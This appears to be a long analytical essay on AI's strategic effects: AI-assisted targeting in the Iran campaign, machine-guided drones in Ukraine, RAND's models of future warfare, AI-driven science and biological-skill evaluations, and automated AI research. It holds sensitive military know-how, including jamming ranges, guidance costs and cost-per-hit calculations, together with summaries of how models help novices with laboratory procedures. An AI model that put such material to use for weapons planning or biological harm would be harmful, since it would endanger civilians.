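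On the first day in Iran, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show the change. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Klare writes that AI's role is unclear. Even if AI played no part, the case shows the risk of a faster kill chain, which leaves people less time to notice that a map is outdated before a strike. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions (automation bias), so a human check can become a formality.

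Hitting 13,000 targets does not amount to winning. Arquilla (2026) judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed in Iran even with AI's help.

A contract dispute that year also showed that the Pentagon depended on one AI supplier, and that a state can lose a capability it rents. Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language functions, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and, on May 1, increased the number of AI suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight.

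### Machine guidance in Ukraine

Guidance has been the weak point of drones in Ukraine. Most have a remote pilot, and Scharre (2024) points out in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that such drones are useless once jamming cuts the link. The most detailed account of autonomy as a remedy is CSIS's 2025 report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the report.

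Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. The pilot of a guided drone finds the target on the video feed from beyond that range, typically up to a kilometre away, and switches on the guidance. One algorithm then tracks the target in the video while another flies the drone, and neither needs the radio link. The Fourth Law, a manufacturer, told Bondar that its guidance module costs $50 to $100.

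The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. These drones don't meet that definition, because a person still picks the target. Even when Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, people steered the machines remotely.

Bondar's interviewees said that guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. Several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the companies sell the modules, and interviews are weaker evidence than a count of missions. The report describes the gain as three- to fourfold, although the midpoints of the two ranges imply fivefold. The best pilots would gain less, since they already hit with 30–50% of their drones. A hit may also only disable a tank, because the drone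 will probably reach it but may miss the thin armour.

Ordinary soldiers probably benefit most. They can learn the automatic mode in half an hour to a day, whereas flying by hand takes long practice.

Few drones had AI guidance at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases, and suggested that killing power could rise twelvefold. The twelvefold figure looks too high. If half the drones hit 75% of the time and the rest 15%, the average is 45%, three times the rate without AI guidance. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

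Preparation takes much of the effort in long-range strikes, and better guidance would not produce the intelligence that mission plans need. Some Ukrainian drones cross a 60 km strip of Russian jamming by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images. Their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. Another drone, the Lyutyi, has reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One Lyutyi operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission and still flies the final approach mostly by hand.

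### What a hit costs

If one drone in five hits, a force needs five drones per hit on average. In general:

**cost per hit = cost of one drone ÷ probability of a hit**

A $1,000 drone costs about $6,700 per hit at a 15% hit rate and about $1,300 at 75%. A $100 guidance module raises the cost at 75% to about $1,500 per hit. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate from 15% to only 16.5%. For a skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time without guidance, the cost is $2,500 per hit.

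Countermeasures lower the probability. Suppose that one in three objects attacked is a decoy, that interceptors stop half of all drones, and that stronger jamming disables half of the remaining remotely piloted drones but only a tenth of the remaining guided ones. These rates are invented for illustration. Each row of the table adds a countermeasure to those in the row above.

| Conditions | Remote pilot: chance of a real hit | Cost per hit | Machine guidance: chance of a real hit | Cost per hit |
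|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported hit rates | 15% | $6,700 | 75% | $1,300 |
| With decoys | 10% | $10,000 | 50% | $2,000 |
| With interceptors too | 5% | $20,000 | 25% | $4,000 |
| With stronger jamming too | 2.5% | $40,000 | 22.5% | $4,400 |

Decoys and interceptors together triple the cost of both kinds of attack, so guidance keeps its fivefold advantage. Jamming widens the advantage to ninefold.

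The table's figures are based on the assumption that decoys fool people and software equally often. Bondar reports that AI can recognise some decoys that deceive the human eye, but that advanced camouflage also confuses algorithms, so developers have to keep retraining them on new footage. A defender gains from a decoy if it costs less than the attacker spends on hitting it. Better guidance lowers that limit, from $6,700 at a 15% hit rate to $1,300 at 75%.

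A defender can sensibly spend far more than $1,000 on an interceptor to save a tank worth millions. The danger is that the defender will run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones.

### AI pilots and RAND's four competitions

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has shown that AI can fly a fighter. In August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights, though the simulator gave the software exact information about its opponent. In September 2023, AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over, and DARPA did not disclose who won.

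Removing the pilot from an aircraft may matter more than flying it better than a pilot could. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat or yearly training hours, and it can sit in storage like a missile. A country could therefore buy many more of them and accept heavier losses.

This choice between many cheap weapons and a few excellent ones is one of the four competitions in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND. The other three are hiding versus finding, centralised versus dispersed command, and cyber offence versus cyber defence.

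On quantity against quality, ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how the RAND report uses Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War:

**fighting strength = lethality of each unit × (number of units)²**

The number is squared because each extra aircraft adds firepower and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force of 300 fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. A fleet of 950 cheaper aircraft has a strength of 950², or 902,500, and would win with about 300 aircraft left. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s, and so less than a force of 300.

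The cheaper force's win depends on every aircraft being able to fire at any enemy, although ScienceBlog writes that it wins every time. If the battle breaks up into separate duels, doubling a force only doubles its strength, which *Drones and the Changing Character of War* describes as the rule before machine guns and modern artillery. The 300 better fighters then win easily, with a strength of 2,700 against 950.

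A numerical advantage also does little good against an enemy that nobody can find. RAND's researchers expect AI to help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. Software could direct decoys, send false radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. Searching is also mathematically difficult, because combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. However, that limit applies to the worst cases, and a rough answer is often good enough to aim a missile.

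*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argued that technologies of misdirection were winning against those of detection. US officials quoted in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) expect AI to make the information environment even less transparent. The campaign in Iran is poor evidence against these views because many of its targets were factories and other fixed sites. The contest between misdirection and detection matters most for submarines and mobile missiles, on which nuclear retaliation may depend.

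RAND's researchers favour mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units choose how to reach them. They do not expect AI to lead to either a single, highly capable headquarters or swarms that make their own decisions, because headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not. Jamming strengthens their case because it can cut connections. The Cipher Brief notes that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or equipment that must work when the connection fails.

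*The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) goes further and predicts that the side that waits for human approval will lose. That is plausible for shooting down a drone that is seconds away, but much less so for a planned strike on a building, where ten minutes of checking is a minor delay and might have saved a school.

RAND's researchers expect cyber defenders to gain if AI writes code with fewer flaws. But military AI gives intruders a new target. Someone who broke into a targeting system could delete launchers from its target list or mark a hospital as a barracks.

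### China's forces

Outsiders know more about China's plans for military AI than about how well its systems perform. A RAND (2026) study of open sources describes "intelligentization", the integration of AI into military operations and strategy, as a top priority of Xi Jinping that supports the Chinese military's aim of matching or surpassing US forces by mid-century. The Cipher Brief, drawing on the 2026 US threat assessment, describes China as rapidly deploying autonomous drones and including drone swarms in its military doctrine. These are a rival government's judgements, and they concern effort more than results. The Cipher Brief's only example of Chinese forces using DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, is in military healthcare. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat record to compare with Ukraine's.

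### Skill against equipment

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces explains victory better than its numbers or technology do. Modern firepower is so deadly that troops survive only by using cover, spreading out and coordinating infantry with artillery and tanks. An army that does this well can reduce the effect of superior weapons. In 2023 Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine and found that, despite the use of drones, tank losses were proportionally no heavier than in the Second World War.

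Evidence of rapid copying supports his view. CNAS (2024) found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other. Bondar reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, though encryption makes the software slower to copy.

Maven is the strongest example of successful military AI, but Probasco calls it perhaps more of an organisational feat than a technical one. Soldiers and developers improved it together in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise, under officers who understood artillery, software and contracts. The rest of the Pentagon has found this hard to repeat. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

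The drone figures are the best evidence against Biddle. If they are right, a soldier with a day's training and a cheap module hits more often than an expert without one, so equipment has replaced a piloting skill that took months to learn. But someone still has to bring the drone teams within range, keep them alive and send troops forward before the enemy recovers.

RAND's researchers accept much of this, since they regard exploiting AI as an organisational challenge as much as a technical one. The remaining disagreement is over whether large numbers of cheap weapons can let a less skilled army beat a more skilled one. The war in Ukraine has not settled this, because both armies have drones and have learned to hide from them.

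## Speeding up science and engineering

Drones, decoys and interceptors all begin as research projects, so an AI that speeds up research could shift the military balance even if it is never used in combat. It could also bring a country better medicines, batteries and chips. AI helps researchers in four main ways: it predicts the properties of things nobody has measured, searches through possible designs, suggests hypotheses and runs experiments. It has been most successful in prediction and design, which are done mostly on computers.

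### Predicting shapes and materials

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from about 170,000 known structures to predict the position of each atom. AlphaFold's typical error in the contest was roughly the width of an atom, about a third of the next best entrant's. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

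AlphaFold learned from half a century of careful measurements in one public archive, and few fields have anything similar. Data is still a critical bottleneck, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), because researchers mostly collect it in conventional ways that don't suit training models. Nature's *Mutating every DNA letter of a genome shows surprising effects* (September 2026) reported that leading AI models failed to predict the consequences of rewriting a virus's entire DNA code.

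In materials science, a correct prediction can still be of little use. In 2023 Google DeepMind published results from GNoME, a system that proposes new crystals by altering known ones. A neural network estimates whether each candidate would be stable, a slower physics calculation checks the promising ones, and the network then trains on the results. GNoME produced about 380,000 crystals that it predicted would be stable. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of them.

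The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were familiar materials with one element swapped for a similar one, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Stability is also only the first requirement. An aircraft maker, for example, needs to know whether a material absorbs radar, survives rain and can be made by the tonne.

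The A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley, tried to automate the experiments too. Its robots mixed and heated powders, software identified the product from X-ray measurements, and an AI chose another recipe if the first failed. The team reported in 2023 that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues reanalysed the measurements a year later and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials whose atoms are arranged more randomly than the software assumed. The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The A-Lab did show that robots can run experiments day and night, but an expert still had to check what they made.

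### Designing proteins, drugs and chips

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* described a test in which two Claude models designed small proteins, called binders, to attach to 15 targets. Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran specialised design programs that the field already uses, and picked the candidates most likely to work. Staff approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no scientific advice after the initial instructions. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the designs.

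Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and at least one worked for 14 of the 15 targets. The best set-up succeeded with 35% of its designs, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. None of 90 designs worked against one large, smooth bacterial protein. Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, also failed on an inflammation-linked target where Opus 4.8 succeeded.

Most of the targets were standard ones that researchers had studied for years, and the instructions ran to about 30,000 tokens, so the work started with a lot of human knowledge. Adaptyv Bio concluded that Claude was at least expert-level at operating protein design tools, but not that AI could now cure diseases. Anthropic acknowledges that small binders are not a standard type of drug, and that finding a molecule that binds tightly is only the first step towards a drug.

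A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, a rate well above the industry average. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 passed, which is about average. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI had become better at designing molecules than at choosing which biological process to target.

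The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the protein targeted by rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design the drug itself. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Only 18 patients received that dose, so a larger trial could easily produce a different result.

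Chip design resembles programming in that engineers can test a circuit in simulation before anyone makes it. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips, though outside researchers dispute whether it beats good commercial software. In 2025 another Google system, AlphaEvolve, found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. The engineers checked the change and put it into a forthcoming chip. But manufacturing a chip still takes months and depends on machines that very few companies can build.

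### A new enzyme system and a dispute over credit

An AI that suggests where to look could matter more than one that answers questions people have already asked. The best-known attempt at this involves reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from RNA, a working copy of genetic information. Researchers usually search genetic databases with software that looks for features chosen in advance. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that such software misses anything unusual outside those features, and that experts who might notice it can't read billions of sequences.

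*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an all-Anthropic team asked Claude to find new systems of this kind among 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed the work, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. The search used 216 million tokens, about 1% of what the Maven targeting system used on one day of the war in Iran.

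Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on September 23 that one AI agent had noticed a long run of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. Before it reported the find, the agent worked out how many repeats there were and checked both known systems and published papers for anything similar. The pattern drew attention because CRISPR, now the basis of a powerful gene-editing tool, was also first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA.

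Human scientists do all of Anthropic's laboratory work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). They found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, which suggests the repeats have a function. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or can edit a gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished work, which he had kept in a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks the search more likely relied on much more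 human direction and earlier knowledge than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

The people using the agents were experts. Four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and its first author, Peter Yoon, had previously worked on the Innovative Genomics Institute's search for relatives of a CRISPR enzyme. Choosing to search reverse transcriptases was a large part of the discovery. For a strategist, whether the agents could have made the discovery without Mestre's data matters more than who deserves the credit. If they could have, a day of computing found a pattern that specialists had worked on for years. Outsiders cannot know until they can compare Mestre's unpublished work with Anthropic's.

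### Why laboratory work limits the gain

The enzyme search took less than a day, but finding out what the enzyme does may take years. As in the kill chain, the slow steps limit the gain from speeding up the others. Let p be the share of the project that AI speeds up, and s the number of times faster that part becomes:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)**

If thinking takes up 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it runs about 1.6 times faster. Even instant thinking would make it only about 1.7 times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a computer designer who applied the same reasoning to processors in 1967.

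| Share of the project that AI speeds up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the protein test, Claude took one or two days to do design work that can take a specialist weeks, but making and testing the proteins still took weeks. If each stage used to take four weeks, cutting design to two days would shorten the project from 56 days to 30, making it about 1.9 times as fast.

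The formula is too pessimistic because it treats the amount of laboratory work as fixed, and a better hypothesis can make some experiments unnecessary. If AI made the thinking ten times faster and also halved the number of experiments, the project in the first example would run 2.9 times faster instead of 1.6. Better choices can also matter more than speed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Raising the success rate from one in ten to two in ten would double the number of new drugs without making any trial shorter.

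Some of the delay in experimental work is time spent in queues. Anthropic gave Claude the raw measurements from a routine check of a chemical's identity and purity, and Claude returned results within 25 minutes. The contract laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement because the samples sat in a queue, although staff spent only about two minutes processing each spectrum by hand. AI and robots can shorten queues, but they can do much less about the months it takes to see whether a patient improves or a coating corrodes.

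### Which discoveries would shift power

Pruet and colleagues list four advances that could disturb deterrence. The table's last column adds a rough judgement of how much work each would need outside a computer.

| Advance | Possible effect | Work outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Coatings that absorb radar and infrared | Aircraft and ships become harder to detect | Making the coating, flight tests, refitting a fleet |
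| Undersea sensors that do not rely on sound | Missile submarines become easier to find | Building the sensors and placing them at sea |
| New ways to break encryption | Rivals can read or forge messages | Almost none |
| Denser batteries | Cheap drones stay in action for longer | Developing a safe battery, building factories |

Encryption differs from the other three because an AI can find a mathematical attack and test it on the same computer, as it did with HAWK, so no laboratory work slows it down and outsiders see nothing. The other three need physical work that takes years and leaves traces, such as test flights and unusual orders for materials. Pruet and colleagues note that science's dependence on people has given rivals some transparency, which helps keep relations stable. Some of that transparency will remain as long as discoveries need laboratories.

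A stealth coating would probably give its inventor the longest lead. Like stealth aircraft, it has no commercial market to spread it, and a rival would have trouble copying it from photographs. A lead in batteries would be harder to keep, because car makers all over the world want them and China already makes about three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. If an American laboratory discovered a better battery, Chinese factories could end up producing most of the supply.

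Advances in undersea sensing depend heavily on materials that do not exist yet. Superconductors can detect the tiny magnetic disturbance caused by a metal hull, but they need extreme cooling. AI has shown some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026.

Other discoveries would shift power by making one country less dependent on another. Researchers are using AI to look for substitutes for rare earths, which are metals used in many motors and guidance systems. China dominates the refining of these metals, and a good substitute would weaken its ability to threaten to cut off supplies. Medicines can also shift power. Pruet and colleagues cite the historian Daniel Headrick's account of how quinine, a malaria treatment, helped European armies extend their reach in the nineteenth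 century.

### Testing biological skills

The same biological knowledge can help someone develop a treatment or a weapon, so evaluators test models for skills that would serve either purpose. They ask the models specialist questions, have them write step-by-step laboratory instructions and diagnose failed experiments, and measure how much the models help beginners.

Models do very well on written scientific tasks. AISI found that by late 2025, every leading model it tested was better than human experts at diagnosing problems with experiments, and the best scored almost 90% higher. Non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for a difficult procedure, compared with people who had only the internet.

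AI systems have made similar progress in data analysis. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) introduced a set of research problems based on biological data. Tokenfeed reports that Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the 76 problems that human experts could solve, and 30% of the 23 that none of the experts consulted could solve.

Hands-on laboratory work is harder for AI to speed up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. AISI is more worried because, in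 its internal studies, beginners with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But the keenest participants may have used the model most, so the trial, which assigned people to groups at random, is stronger evidence. However, it tested models from mid-2025, and current ones may help more.

A state weapons programme already has the practised hands, suitable equipment and experience in spotting mistakes that beginners lack. A state therefore has more reason to ask how much AI helps trained scientists, but public tests provide less evidence about that. One task given to Mythos Preview comes closer to measuring it. The model must learn from a few measurements how a genetic sequence affects function, then design better sequences. The profile *Dyno Therapeutics* says that 57 specialists have attempted the same task, so evaluators can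 compare the model's results with theirs.

Developers have responded by restricting access. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it redirected many biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers. Such limits hinder legitimate scientists as well as dangerous users. Like the safeguards against hacking, they do not affect states that use their own models or open-weight ones.

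### Will science as a whole speed up?

Predictions about the overall effect range from a tenfold acceleration to a slowdown. Microsoft's chief executive, quoted by Pruet and colleagues, wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. Both would mean science running about ten times faster. The formula above implies that AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work to achieve this, so faster thinking alone would not be enough.

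Amodei accepts that experiments take time, but argues that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology and that AI could produce more of them. These discoveries are often new tools, such as CRISPR or cheap DNA sequencing. A better tool speeds up laboratory work, so the slow 60% in the first example would shrink. Others who expect acceleration hope that AI will connect findings from fields whose researchers rarely communicate, recheck old results continuously and link hypotheses directly to automated experiments.

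The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that more output means more progress. They warn that if AI makes better predictions from a wrong theory, researchers may keep the theory longer. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions fairly well for centuries by adding circles to their model. Kapoor and Narayanan have also documented a common mistake in which information from the test data leaks into a model's training and makes the model look more accurate than it is. In 2023 they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields.

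This warning applies most to fields where the work ends with a good prediction, and less to weapons laboratories and drug companies, which can benefit from a coating or a molecule that works even if nobody understands why. A state could therefore gain a lot from AI even if it did little for fundamental science.

Few studies have measured how much AI speeds up research, and the most striking result is no longer credible. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 preprint by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after receiving an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data.

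A sounder but less direct study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), analysed 41 million papers. It found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. More productive scientists may be quicker to take up AI, so the tools may not explain the whole difference in output. Most of the papers also predate agents that can carry out a research task by themselves. The narrowing is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, since researchers with AI tools tend to move towards questions that already have plenty of data.

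## Automating software and AI research

AI tools are unusually well suited to AI research. Programs can score many of its results, nearly all of its experiments run on computers, and the companies that do it have detailed records of their own work. It therefore has fewer of the delays that hold back chemistry and medicine. It also differs from the other capabilities because its products can help with further research. A radar-absorbing coating makes aircraft harder to find but doesn't help anyone invent the next coating, whereas an AI that is good at AI research can help build a better AI, which may then be better at hacking, mathematics and AI research itself.

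### Is it still narrow?

Dafoe listed AI research among his strategic domains but also named it as one of the developments that could speed up progress in all the others at once, which makes it hard to classify.

There is a good case for calling automated software and AI research a narrow capability. It is one kind of work with one kind of product, and a system can do much of it while being useless at other tasks. For example, a program that makes training code run faster does not need to be able to negotiate or find submarines.

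The argument against calling AI research a narrow capability is that a research company's work includes choosing projects, reading other people's results, debugging, managing long experiments and explaining what they found. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other office work too, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that the skills would also transfer to the rest of science. So far AI has automated many of the individual tasks, which are narrow, but not the whole job, so "narrow" still fits, though less well each year.

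### AlphaEvolve's savings

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a modest demonstration of AI improving AI. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes to a program. An automatic test checks and scores each new version, and the best versions go back to Gemini as starting points for the next round. The method works only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. It also trimmed a circuit in Google's AI chips and sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%. The faster calculation shortened the training by only 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken up about a twentieth of the time. Gemini, which AlphaEvolve uses, therefore helped to speed up its own training, though by far too little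 to start a rapid cycle of improvement. The saving in labour was larger, because AlphaEvolve needed only days of automated experiments to optimise the calculation, while experts used to spend weeks on this kind of work.

### What AI does in the laboratories now

Building a leading model takes ideas, code to implement them, experiments to test them, and computing power.

Automation has gone furthest with code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Human review of this code has become a bottleneck, and Claude now also checks every change. In a test on old code, this check caught about a third of the bugs that had caused past failures of Anthropic's chatbot.

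AI is also very good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so similar gains are unlikely in the training of a full-sized model.

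By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by the company's research staff. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

The evidence on whether AI agents can produce good research ideas is mixed. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

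Anthropic also asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A judge, another copy of Claude with access to how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview would therefore be more useful for second opinions than for directing a project.

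OpenAI's records point the same way. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless considers that it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

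Computing power is the hardest of the four to increase. AI can get more out of existing chips, as AlphaEvolve did, but new chip factories take years to build.

### How much faster the work goes

The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent said they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

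Such polls are weak evidence. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Controlled trials would be better, but they are becoming difficult to run. METR began one in August 2025 but concluded that its data were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their absence probably made AI look less useful than it is.

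In July METR (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output. One standard economic formula gives:

**gain in research output = (gain in code)^(share of time once spent on coding)**

If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that a line of code is as useful as before. If the real gain in code is only fourfold, research output doubles.

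Faster researchers still have to wait for computing power, so a company's progress speeds up by less than its staff do. Estimates of how much less vary widely. Anthropic estimated that the speed-up among its staff would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets this as about a 40-fold speed-up and guesses that a fivefold one would be enough.

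The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied private data. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main calculation, in which Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

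*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same report was less cautious, giving a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and calling a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's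 July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Neither a rival government nor Anthropic's own could have learned this from the published report.

### The feedback model

Automation could keep raising the pace of AI research rather than doubling it once. In the extreme case, called an "intelligence explosion", AI research speeds itself up until years of progress take months or less. Chan and colleagues use a model from the economics of innovation to ask when this could happen.

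Let A be the quality of a developer's software, measured by how much AI work it gets from a fixed set of chips, and let E be the amount of research effort. The model is:

**growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β**

Here λ is the return to research effort, which determines how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work on it. The rate at which ideas get harder to find as the software improves is β. If AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more or better researchers, so E rises in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to:

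**A^(λ − β)**

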